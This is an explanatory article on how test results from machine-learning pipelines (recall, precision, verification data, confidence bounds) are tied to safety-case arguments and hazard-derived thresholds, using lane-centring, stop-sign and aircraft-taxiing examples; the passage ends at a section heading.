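# Linking machine-learning test results to safety requirements in a safety case

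## What a safety case and a machine-learning pipeline each contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require one, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). When part of the system is a machine-learning (ML) model, such as the object detector in a self-driving car, developers collect examples and a training program adjusts the model until it fits them. No engineer writes out what the software should do with each input. Much of the evidence for safety then consists of test scores from an ML pipeline, the automated steps that turn data into a trained, tested and deployed model. Safety engineers build the argument and data scientists build the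 pipeline, usually with separate tools, and the two groups sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

### A small safety case

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York created in the early 1990s. The current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021); the initials stand for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British safety-engineering body. Here is a cut-down version of an example from Paterson and colleagues, for a car that must recognise stop signs:

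- Goal G1 (a rectangle): the stop-sign detector meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car will drive.
- Context C1 (a box with rounded ends, attached to G1): a description of those roads and driving conditions, known as the operational design domain (ODD).
- Assumption A1 (an oval marked "A", attached to G1): the engineers who analysed the whole car gave the detector the right requirements.
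- Strategy S1 (a parallelogram under G1): argue over each requirement separately.
- Goal G2: within 80 metres of a stop sign, the detector finds the sign in at least 95% of camera frames.
- Goal G3: where there is no stop sign, the detector reports one in fewer than 1% of frames.
- Solutions Sn1 and Sn2 (circles): the test reports for G2 and G3.

A goal is a claim that can be true or false and needs support. Solid arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows attach the context and the assumption. By drawing the solid arrows, the author asserts that G2 and G3, if true, are enough to establish G1, and that the report behind Sn1 is enough to establish G2. A reviewer could fairly reject the step from G2 and G3 to G1 because it omits a further requirement from Paterson and colleagues, that the detector place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

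C1 holds for everything beneath G1, so the 95% claimed in G2 applies only to those roads. A1 is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. If the analysis of the whole car should have produced 99% instead of 95%, the car could pass every test and still be dangerous. The argument for 95% belongs in the safety case for the whole car.

A solution in GSN refers to an item of evidence but does not contain it. The text in Sn1 might be only "Detector verification report, issue 3". Completing a diagram does not prove its claims. The working group states that GSN only documents an author's argument and leaves the reader to judge how well it is supported.

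The main alternative to GSN is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation, from the safety consultancy Adelard. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes only three kinds of node. Claims work as they do in GSN. An argument node serves roughly the same purpose as a GSN strategy, and the author may leave it out where the step is obvious. An evidence node refers to a report. CAE has no symbol for context, so the author writes it into the claim. G1, for example, would have to name the roads and conditions. If the ODD changes, an engineer using CAE has to check every claim that repeats it, whereas one using GSN can edit C1 once.

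### What the pipeline leaves behind

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running ML systems in production, divides the path from raw data to a working model into eight steps. The table merges the first two and lists for each step the records an engineer could consult later.

| Step | What happens | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and analysis | The team selects data and studies its format and statistics | Dataset version, expected format, summary statistics |
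| Data preparation | The team cleans the data and splits it into training, validation and test sets | Prepared splits, preparation code |
| Training | A program fits the model; the team tries different settings | Code commit (the identifier of a saved version of the code), settings, model file |
| Evaluation | The team runs the model on the test set | Metrics |
| Validation | The team compares the metrics with a baseline | Comparison, decision to deploy or not |
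| Serving | The team installs the model in its target, such as a device in a car | Deployed model version, deployment logs |
| Monitoring | Software watches the inputs and the model's performance | Operating logs, alerts, sometimes a signal to retrain |

A run is one execution of training or testing, logged with its code, data, settings and results. Experiment tracking is the automatic logging of runs so that people can compare and reproduce them. In MLflow, an open-source tracking tool, a run has metadata (settings, metrics, start and end times) and output files such as the model. A long training run may save ten versions of the model. MLflow 3 gives each one its own identifier, and a developer can link a metric to one saved model and one dataset. A result recorded as "recall 0.95 for this file on these images" is much closer to something a safety engineer can use than "recall 0.95" alone.

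The link between a test result and its model and dataset depends on the developer passing the model's identifier and the dataset in the logging command. The code version can be missing too. MLflow's older documentation listed the code commit only for runs that a developer launched as a packaged "Project".

The pipeline's validation step also does not match G2. Google Cloud advises teams to promote a new model only if it performs better than the one in production or another baseline, whereas G2 sets an absolute threshold of 95%. A model can therefore beat its predecessor and still fall short of 95%, or do slightly worse than its predecessor and stay comfortably above 95%.

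### Accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose the detector answers one question for each camera frame: is there a stop sign ahead? A true positive (TP) is a frame with a sign that the detector reports, and a false negative (FN) is a frame with a sign that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a frame where the detector reports a sign that is not there. A true negative (TN) is a frame with no sign and no report. From these counts Google, in its teaching material for developers, gives the usual formulas:

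- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported signs that are real.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real signs that the detector finds.

The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of sign-free frames that set off a false alarm. It is the quantity in G3. Now take an invented test of 10,000 frames, of which 100 contain a stop sign:

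| | Detector reports a sign | Detector reports no sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 60 (TP) | 40 (FN) | 100 |
| No sign present | 20 (FP) | 9,880 (TN) | 9,900 |

Accuracy is 9,940 out of 10,000, or 99.4%. Recall is 60%, so the detector misses the sign in two out of every five frames that have one. Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Accuracy is high only because nearly all the frames contain no sign. A program that always answered "no sign" would score 99.0%. Google uses the same arithmetic to warn against relying on accuracy when one class is rare.

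This detector fails G2 in the small safety case (60% where the goal needs 95%) and passes G3, with a false positive rate of about 0.2%. It computes a score for each frame and reports a sign when the score is above a cut-off. The developers can make it more sensitive by lowering the cut-off, which tends to increase both the number of signs it finds and the number of false alarms. ML texts call this cut-off the classification threshold. It differs from the threshold in a safety requirement, which is the value that a metric must reach or stay below.

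Say the lower cut-off produces 95 true positives and 90 false positives. Recall is now 95% and the false positive rate about 0.9%, so the results reach the figures in both G2 and G3. Accuracy has gone down, to 99.05%, and precision has fallen to 51%. A data scientist who ranked the two versions by accuracy would have kept the one that misses 40 signs. (Whether 95 hits in 100 frames is enough to support a claim of 95% is a separate, statistical matter.)

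### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the safety argument alongside the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each of its six stages ends with filling in a GSN template with the documents the stage produced.

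In stage 1, scoping, safety engineers allocate some of the whole system's requirements to the ML component. This stage produces G2 and G3, which do not yet refer to any ML technique.

In stage 2 the team turns them into ML safety requirements, which a test of the model can check. AMLAS requires at least one for performance and one for robustness. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a single score that combines precision, recall and how well the detector's boxes fit the signs. They set the threshold at 0.90, which the model must meet across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. The step from hazard to threshold is the hardest to justify and needs separate treatment.

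Stage 3 covers data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because the dataset has too few. Completeness is hard to achieve because the number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 for a detector with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction.

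Developers train the model in stage 4. Training is partly random, so each candidate model is different, and several may meet the requirements. The developers pick one and record their reasons in a development log. The log goes back to *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a 2020 forerunner of AMLAS. In it, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues complained that most ML projects proceeded by ad hoc experiment and lacked the version control that ordinary software teams routinely use.

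Stage 5 is verification, an independent check of the chosen model on data not used in its development. The results become a solution in the argument, but they directly support only the claim that the model meets the requirement on that test data. The argument must also establish, through separate claims, that the data are adequate, that the test platform resembles the real one and that the check was independent.

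In stage 6 the team installs the model and tests it again. In the example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may reduce performance. Because the installed model differs from the one that passed stage 5, the team repeats the verification on the car's own hardware.

Teams have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. But there is still little evidence that it works. Paterson and colleagues present an illustrative example rather than a trial. They list two open questions, how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life. AMLAS also mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed until they are retrained.

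### Development, internal test and verification data

The independence of stage 5 depends on who holds which data. Developers hold and use the development data to train and tune the model, and the internal test data to compare finished candidates and decide whether to do another round of development. A separate assurance team collects the verification data and, in the process that Picardi and colleagues describe, withholds it from the developers until there is a final model.

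The assurance team keeps its test set hidden so that the developers cannot train the model on it. Suppose the set includes an image of a sign half hidden by a branch in fog, and the detector misses the sign. If the developers had the image, they could add it to the training set and fix that one error without fixing the general weakness. The internal test data cannot replace the hidden set, because the developers have already used results from the internal tests to adjust the model.

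Development and verification data also differ in content. Development data should be balanced and complete, while the people collecting verification data look for realistic cases that could make the model fail, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Hard cases are therefore over-represented in the verification data, so a recall of 93% on that data does not estimate recall in ordinary driving. The requirement has to specify whether its threshold applies to recall on the verification data or in ordinary driving.

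An ordinary pipeline has nothing that corresponds to the verification data in AMLAS. The test set in Google Cloud's steps matches AMLAS's internal test data, so "test recall 96%" from a data scientist and "verification recall 96%" from an assurance team are different pieces of evidence. The word "validation" is also ambiguous. To a data scientist, a validation set is part of the development data and model validation is the check before release, whereas in stage 2 of AMLAS, validation means checking that the requirements themselves are right.

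Hidden verification data can become less useful with repeated use. When verification fails, AMLAS requires the team to return to an earlier stage, and the developers learn something about the hidden data from the reason for the failure. A team that repeats this process many times needs fresh verification data.

### Why the two sides drift apart

Safety engineers keep documents such as a system description, an ODD and a test report, each with an issue number, while data scientists keep records of pipeline runs. The run records that Google Cloud recommends have fields for component versions, settings, metrics and output files, but not for the claim that a metric supports. A GSN solution has an identifier and a line of free text. An engineer can type a run's identifier into that line, but GSN doesn't require this, and linking the solution to the run record takes additional tools.

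The difference in speed makes this worse. In the manual pipelines that Google Cloud describes, teams deploy a new model only a couple of times a year, and a person can rewrite a report at that pace. An automated pipeline may retrain daily, weekly or monthly, or whenever new data arrive or performance drops. Weekly retraining produces 52 models a year. Even retraining on unchanged data may produce a different model, as *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) points out.

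According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas AI systems keep changing through retraining, fine-tuning and new data. If the model comes from an outside supplier, the system's owner may not control when it changes. One remedy is to write an expiry condition into the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of a case for a general-purpose AI model, calls for explicit limits by model version and reassessment after events such as a model update.

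Without such a condition, the gap is easy to overlook. Suppose a detector reaches 96% recall in January, and the safety team approves the report and enters its number in Sn1. In February the pipeline retrains the model on new images and recall falls to 94%. The tracking tool records both figures, but the diagram still cites the January report as support for the 95% in G2, even though the model it describes is no longer in the car.

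## How a system hazard becomes a threshold on accuracy, precision and recall

In the stop-sign example, the 95% in goal G2 came from an analysis of the whole car, and the safety case for the detector took it as given. That analysis starts with hazards, the ways the car could hurt someone, and has to end with numbers that can be checked by testing the model. The step from hazards to numbers is often missing. According to *The Missing Link*, a proposal for automated driving, vehicle safety cases set requirements for the whole system and newer safety cases cover only the perception component, but nobody supplies the argument that connects the two.

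*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through one such derivation from the vehicle down to the model. Its numbers are specific enough to check, and several fail that check.

### From the vehicle to the camera frame

The system is automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A camera films the road, an ML model finds the lane markings in each frame, tracking software uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the speed is a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, identified five vehicle-level safety goals for a generic system of this kind. Shahbeigi and colleagues follow one hazard, in which the car leaves its lane unintentionally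 and may hit something.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays inside the safe drivable area in all ODD conditions, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The car's estimated sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; the tolerated failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker extrapolates from old detections for no more than 0.94 seconds |
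| ML component | Limits on position error, false markings and missed markings, and fewer than 94 consecutive frames with no detection |
| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, average mean squared error of correct detections below 0.66 m |

A probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in 100 million hours of driving. Slightly less than half of that probability is allocated to errors in sideways position, based on published failure rates for the components of self-driving cars. The 0.66 metres comes from the paper's calculation of the safe drivable area. A centred car has 0.95 metres of free lane on each side, so a 0.66-metre error still leaves it 0.29 metres inside the line.

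The limits in frames depend on the camera's frame rate. Ninety-four frames in 0.94 seconds implies 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) used a camera that takes 30 frames per second. With that camera, 143 frames would last 4.8 seconds and the car would travel 148 metres. Anyone who reuses a requirement counted in frames has to convert it back to seconds first.

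### The requirement template

Engineers often write requirements in a fixed sentence pattern. In one common pattern, EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), the requirement would be that the detector passes the positions of the lane markings to the tracker whenever the markings are visible. No test of an ML model could settle whether it meets this, because every such model gets some frames wrong and the sentence does not say how many are too many. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a longer template:

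[{context}] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

Here are the fields with the figures from the perception requirement filled in:

| Field | Meaning | Lane-centring example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Highway in sunshine |
| Condition | What has to be true at the time | Lane markings are visible |
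| Metric | A measurable quantity | Error in sideways position |
| Relation and acceptance criteria | The threshold | Shall not exceed 0.66 m |
| Input number | The frames over which to judge it | For more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often a violation is tolerable | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | How firmly the requirement has to hold | Left for later work |

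The input number is the most useful addition because it lets a requirement distinguish a single wrong frame from a long run of them. One wrong frame is harmless if the tracker can bridge it, but 143 in a row may put the car in the next lane. The confidence field is the least settled. Shahbeigi and colleagues illustrate it with "always" or "at least 90% of the time", which describe how often a condition holds, but then say that it reflects uncertainty about the requirement.

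The template extends FRET, a requirements language designed for components with predictable behaviour. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) later added a probability field to FRET itself, so an engineer can write "with probability > 0.99" and have software translate the sentence into formal logic. The extended language still has no field for confidence.

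### Checking the accuracy threshold

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the accuracy threshold by requiring the probability of failing on all 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They assume that errors tend to persist, and model this with a failure probability that grows by a factor of 1.05 per frame. They conclude that the initial failure probability must be below 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of at least 0.973. If frames failed independently, the requirement would be almost no constraint, because a detector that was wrong 86% of the time would still have a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of getting all 143 frames wrong.

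The growth model as described doesn't give 0.027. Growth of 5% per frame over 143 frames multiplies the starting value by about 1,070 and turns 0.027 into 29, which cannot be a probability. One can reproduce the figure by assuming that frame *i*, counting from zero, fails with probability 0.027 × 1.05ⁱ and multiplying all 143 terms together, but the terms exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards. Capping them at 1 permits an initial failure probability of about 0.24, or an accuracy of 0.76. This error therefore makes the accuracy threshold stricter, which is the safe direction, but it leaves the value of 0.973 without a sound derivation.

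Shahbeigi and colleagues then set the requirement at 0.889, explaining that they balanced the derived figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This raises the permitted share of wrong frames about fourfold, from 2.7% to 11.1%. Some other part of the car would have to make up for the difference, but the case study does not name that part or quantify its contribution.

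### Checking recall, precision and position error

The thresholds on recall and precision come from two limits. Wrong answers (false negatives plus false positives) may make up at most 2.7% of frames, and frames with no detection (false negatives plus true negatives) at most 79.8%. Shahbeigi and colleagues report that they explored the combinations satisfying both limits and arrived at a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. The two limits alone allow a recall as low as 0.88 and a precision as low as 0.87, so the published thresholds must also depend on some other choice.

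Meeting the thresholds also does not guarantee meeting the limits. In an invented test of 10,000 highway frames, 9,500 contain lane markings. A model with a recall of 0.910 finds the markings in 8,645 of these and misses them in 855. At a precision of 0.995, it also reports markings in about 43 frames that have none. It is therefore wrong on 898 frames, or 9.0%, more than three times the 2.7% from which the thresholds supposedly follow. A model that only just reaches both thresholds stays within both limits only if between 22% and 29% of frames contain markings, which would be unusual for a highway.

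The accuracy requirement of 0.889 is redundant. Any model that meets the other two requirements, a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, has an accuracy of at least 0.906, whatever the mix of frames.

The case study's position requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but squaring errors in metres gives a result in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error can be as large as 0.81 metres, above the 0.66 metres allowed at the perception level. Keeping the typical error to 0.66 metres would require a limit of about 0.44 square metres. Even then, the limit would apply to an average, so a model could meet it while making a few large errors in succession, provided most of its other errors were small.

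Precision and recall also give every error of the same kind equal weight. Shahbeigi and colleagues note that a false marking closer to the car than the real one is more dangerous than one further away, because the car may steer in response to it. *EPSM* (2025) raises the same objection to perception metrics in general and proposes a safety score that weights each detection error by the risk it creates. On DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated accidents, the score identified dangerous errors that the usual metrics miss.

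Shahbeigi and colleagues had little space and deferred the full derivations to a longer paper, so some of these gaps may lie in the write-up and not in the analysis. The university's repository record for the case study lists no follow-up paper. The case study includes a traceability table that connects each model threshold to the top-level figure of 10⁻⁸ and cites the paragraph that justifies each step. A reviewer can use these trace links to find the reasoning, but the reasoning behind the 0.889 figure has a gap even though all its links are in place.

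### Frames that fail together

The 79.8% limit on frames with no detection is easier to reproduce. The tracker can extrapolate for 0.94 seconds, or 94 frames. If each frame independently has a 0.798 probability of no detection, the probability of 94 such frames in a row is 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is the probability for one particular stretch of 94 frames, but an hour at 100 frames per second contains 360,000 frames. The expected number of such runs is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly ten thousand times the 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour in the perception requirement. If the budget is meant to be hourly, like those above it, the limit must be lower. As long as frames are independent, a small reduction from 0.798 to 0.72 is enough.

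A detector's errors in frames a hundredth of a second apart are not independent, because the frames show almost the same piece of road. At 31 metres per second, 94 frames cover 29 metres. If the paint has worn away along all 29 metres, a detector that finds nothing in the first frame will probably find nothing in the other 93.

Suppose a detector detects nothing in 5% of frames, about a sixteenth of the limit, but an empty frame is followed by another with probability 0.95. The average gap then lasts 20 frames, or a fifth of a second. The probability that a given stretch of 94 frames is entirely empty is 0.05 × 0.95⁹³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 700,000 times the intended 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

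Accuracy, precision and recall cannot reveal this problem, since all three are averages that ignore the order of the frames. Shuffling the test results would leave all three scores unchanged but might shorten the longest run of failures from 94 frames to three. A requirement about runs therefore needs a test on unbroken recordings that measures how long the runs last. Part of the limit concerns the road rather than the model. On 30 metres of unmarked road, even a perfect detector would report more than 94 empty frames in a row, all of them true negatives. That part belongs in the ODD, as a condition on which roads the car may use.

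Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some failures are systematic, because a particular input or a gap in the training data can make the model fail every time. They say that developers must eliminate such failures, and that if validation reveals any reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions are invalid and the team must go back through the safety process. The rule is sensible, but it makes the probabilities depend on the developers having found every systematic failure.

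Patel and Jung's (2026) study of LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, shows how much the independence assumption matters in practice. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, they checked whether car detectors met various error limits on two public driving datasets. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted each frame as an independent observation, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording as one observation. One of the datasets has 6,019 validation frames from just 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The sampling error calculated for a test result depends on whether the analyst uses the number of frames or the number of scenes.

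### Dividing the ODD into partial domains

The 10⁻⁸ at the vehicle level applies in all ODD conditions, yet Shahbeigi and colleagues derive their model thresholds for one part of the ODD. They call such a part a partial operational domain (POD), and they extend the requirements to the rest of the ODD by adding more of them:

1. Engineers list the attributes of the ODD that affect the model. Road surface quality is on the list for lane detection, while air temperature may not be. They record the excluded attributes too, so that a reviewer can check the choice.
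2. They start from one domain, POD0, for example a highway in sunshine, and set the performance thresholds there.
3. They vary an attribute to create the next domain. In the case study's illustration, POD1 replaces sun with rain.
4. They attach a set of thresholds to each domain or group of domains, and continue until the domains together cover everything in the ODD that matters to the model.

If the team discovers that another attribute affects the model, it revises the domains and their thresholds. AMLAS treats performance and robustness as separate requirements. Here, robustness means that the model meets its performance thresholds in every partial domain.

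An average over all conditions can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose 90% of the test frames are dry and 10% are rainy, and the model's recall is 99% in the dry and 80% in rain. If markings are equally common in both, overall recall is 97.1%, which is above the threshold of 0.910, but the model misses one marking in five in rain. The mix of weather in a test set seldom matches the mix on the road, so the model should meet the threshold separately in dry weather and in rain. It then also meets the threshold for any mixture of the two, as long as the driving within each resembles the test data.

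Patel and Jung used real clear-weather data to choose a cut-off for discarding uncertain detections, aiming to keep wrong detections to at most 10% of those accepted in an average frame. With this cut-off, the share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections did not get worse in rain, so it would not have revealed the problem. The result comes from the analysis that treats frames as independent. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause, but the result is still a good reason to test each domain separately.

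Merging domains takes some care because the result can appear to cover combinations of conditions that nobody tested. In the illustration, a domain with sun and one with rain combine into a domain that lists both. If the tests had covered sun only by day and rain only by night, the merged domain would list sun, rain, day and night, and would appear to cover rain by day.

*CUBICS* (2026) takes a similar approach but keeps the situations separate for longer. It gives a component a guarantee for each situation, such as rain with high wind, and a probability that the component is currently in that situation. It then combines these into an overall guarantee for the component, which the safety case for the whole system can use.

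### Deriving a threshold for aircraft braking

Aviation has a stricter tradition of budgeting for failure, but engineers mostly assign failure probabilities to hardware. For software, the guidelines prescribe how rigorous the development process must be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) departs from this practice by deriving a per-image threshold for a model from a numerical safety objective.

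The example system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are expected to see the sign themselves, so a malfunction of the warning counts as minor, with an acceptable rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment allowed a missed-sign rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, then halved it to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation because it assumed that an average four-hour flight passes two such signs.

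The model has 12 images in which to find the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. It covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for collecting the images.

Software after the model confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign when the model fails on seven or more. If each image independently has a probability *p* of a miss, the binomial formula gives:

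P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The probability of missing the sign reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers that probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. A miss probability of at most 0.1 per image is the same as a recall of at least 0.9, which a data scientist can test. These figures are easy to reproduce from the published inputs, unlike the lane-centring figures.

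Pai adds a limit on the share of missed images within any set of 12, the tolerable miss ratio, and sets it at 0.187. This is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. Three misses out of 12 exceed this limit, although the confirmation rule allows six. A detector that misses exactly 10% of images, as the requirement permits, would have three or more misses in about 11% of sets. The ratio may be useful as a warning level for further investigation, but as a limit on every set it would reject a compliant detector.

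Like the 0.798 figure, this derivation has the weakness of assuming that errors on successive images are independent. Pai acknowledges that successive images from a moving aircraft are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements, provided that nobody relies on it when verifying that a model meets them. Pai argues that independent errors lie between the best case, a model that is always right, and the worst case, a model that is always wrong, and that a model that verifiably meets the requirements will also meet the budget.

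That defence works only if the team also verifies the requirement for whole signs. A detector could find nine signs out of ten in every image and miss the tenth, perhaps a faded one, in all 12 images. Its recall would be 0.9, so it would pass the per-image test, but it would fail to warn the pilots at one sign in ten, 500 times more often than the budget allows. Pai keeps the 2 × 10⁻⁴ as a requirement on the component, and a test on complete approaches to signs could reveal this failure. However, such a test needs thousands of approaches, and avoiding that was much of the appeal of a per-image threshold.

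The calculation also leaves out false detections. Pai assumes that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign and says that the requirements are too optimistic until the method covers false detections.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 is the international specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI, applies it to the stop-sign detector. By this account, the specification asks the following of a team that derives requirements for an AI system:

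- Each requirement must trace back to something: a safety requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a known cause of failure.
- The team must justify why the derived requirements are reasonable, either because they achieve the safety requirements above them or because they prevent or reduce a known weakness.
- If the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them in only part of its input space, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

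None of this prescribes a formula. The lane-centring study has the trace links, and any dispute would be about whether it justifies 0.889 well enough.

In the stop-sign example, engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles of driving. They divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to encounter over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing a single sign. Each sign appears in many frames, so they then work out how many of those frames need a detection for the car to respond in time. The braking distance determines where they start counting frames. This gives the requirement in G2.

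Hawkins describes these steps but gives no figure for acceptable misses per 1,000 miles or for the number of signs, so readers cannot recalculate the 95%. The next step, from 95% to a mean average precision of 0.90, is also incomplete. Hawkins says that the team must justify that this threshold satisfies all three vehicle-level requirements, including the 1.2-metre limit on position. This means converting distances in metres into overlap between boxes in an image, which the example does not do. Mean average precision is also a composite score, so a strong result on one component can offset a weak result on another.

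The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 as testers added artificial haze to the images, up to a level of 0.5 on their scale. This partial success has to be reported because the vehicle's engineers need to know that the requirement has no support above that level, so that they can restrict the ODD or add another sensor. A partial domain that ends at the same level of haze would put this limit into the requirement itself.

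### Thresholds set by what models can reach

One objection to all these derivations is that the people who write them already know roughly how well current models perform. If every available model would miss a threshold of 0.973 but some would meet 0.889, the writers are under pressure to find reasons for 0.889. The lane-centring study comes close to confirming this when it lists validation results among the grounds for the lower figure, even though a model's performance has no bearing on how many errors the car can safely tolerate.

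Gauerhof and colleagues require that their detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame out of five. They give two reasons: the car's computer has limited power, so the model may be unable to identify every object in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Only the second is a safety argument, and it supports a narrower requirement than the one they wrote. If "one in five" is an average, a detector could miss a pedestrian in six successive frames out of 30 and still comply, although the next component can only handle gaps of one frame.

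Their distance requirement, by contrast, starts from the physics of braking. They say the car must identify pedestrians at 50 metres because it needs about that distance to stop from 60 km/h when it loses 20 km/h every second. This calculation is also wrong. A car braking at that rate stops in three seconds and 25 metres; it would travel 50 metres in three seconds without braking. The mistake leaves a margin of 25 metres, and a reader can find it quickly because the paper gives the inputs.

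Letting model performance influence the threshold is defensible. ISO/PAS 8800 expects teams to refine requirements as they learn from development and testing, and designers can choose how much the system relies on the model for safety. For example, a car with a second sensor or an accurate map can tolerate a weaker camera model. If a team adjusts the threshold this way, it also has to change another part of the safety case by a stated amount.

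In the aircraft example, the designers could make such a trade if no available model achieved a miss probability of 0.1. They could confirm a sign after five detections instead of six, which would raise the permitted miss probability to about 0.177 with the same budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This would also cause more false alarms, which the designers would have to count. Shahbeigi and colleagues could defend 0.889 in the same way by naming the mitigation that compensates for the extra errors and giving its failure rate.

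## Deciding whether test results show that a threshold is met

Suppose a car's detector must find at least 93% of pedestrians. The assurance team tests it on 1,000 pedestrians in the verification data, and it finds 940. The score of 94% is above the threshold, but it describes only those 1,000 pedestrians. The claim in the safety case concerns every pedestrian the car will meet, and a different 1,000 would have produced a slightly different score. A detector that finds just under 93% of pedestrians overall would still find 940 or more in about 12% of such tests.

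### An exact lower bound on recall

The standard remedy is to calculate a lower confidence bound from the score and compare the bound with the threshold. For *k* pedestrians found out of *n*, the exact bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the value of *L* that solves

Σ C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, for i from k to n

The left-hand side is the probability of finding *k* or more pedestrians if the true recall is *L*. With α = 0.05, *L* is the recall at which a result at least this good would occur 5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, *L* is BETA.INV(α, k, n − k + 1). *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) calls the corresponding formula for an upper bound on a failure rate binomial tail inversion.

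For 940 out of 1,000, the lower confidence bound on recall is about 0.926, so the test does not show that recall is at least 0.93. For 9,400 out of 10,000, the score is still 0.94, but the bound is about 0.936, so the test does show it. The stop-sign detector found 95 signs in 100 frames, which equals the required 95%, but its bound is about 0.90, so the test does not show that the requirement is met. A score exactly at the threshold is not enough at any test size, because the bound is always below the score.

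The 95% confidence level means that if the detector's true recall is below 0.93, a test like this will wrongly support the claim at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% chance of being good enough. The requirement template of Shahbeigi and colleagues has a confidence field that they left for later work, and a figure of this kind could fill it.

A good detector can also fail a small test. With 1,000 pedestrians, a detector must find at least 944 to pass. A detector with a true recall of 0.94 is better than required, but it would find that many only about a third of the time. The team needs roughly 3,800 pedestrians to give it an 80% chance of passing. The team should calculate the required sample size before collecting the data, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a failed test is due to a poor detector or too small a sample.

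Many tools use a normal approximation instead of the exact formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, advises against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Many tests of rare conditions have fewer than that.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

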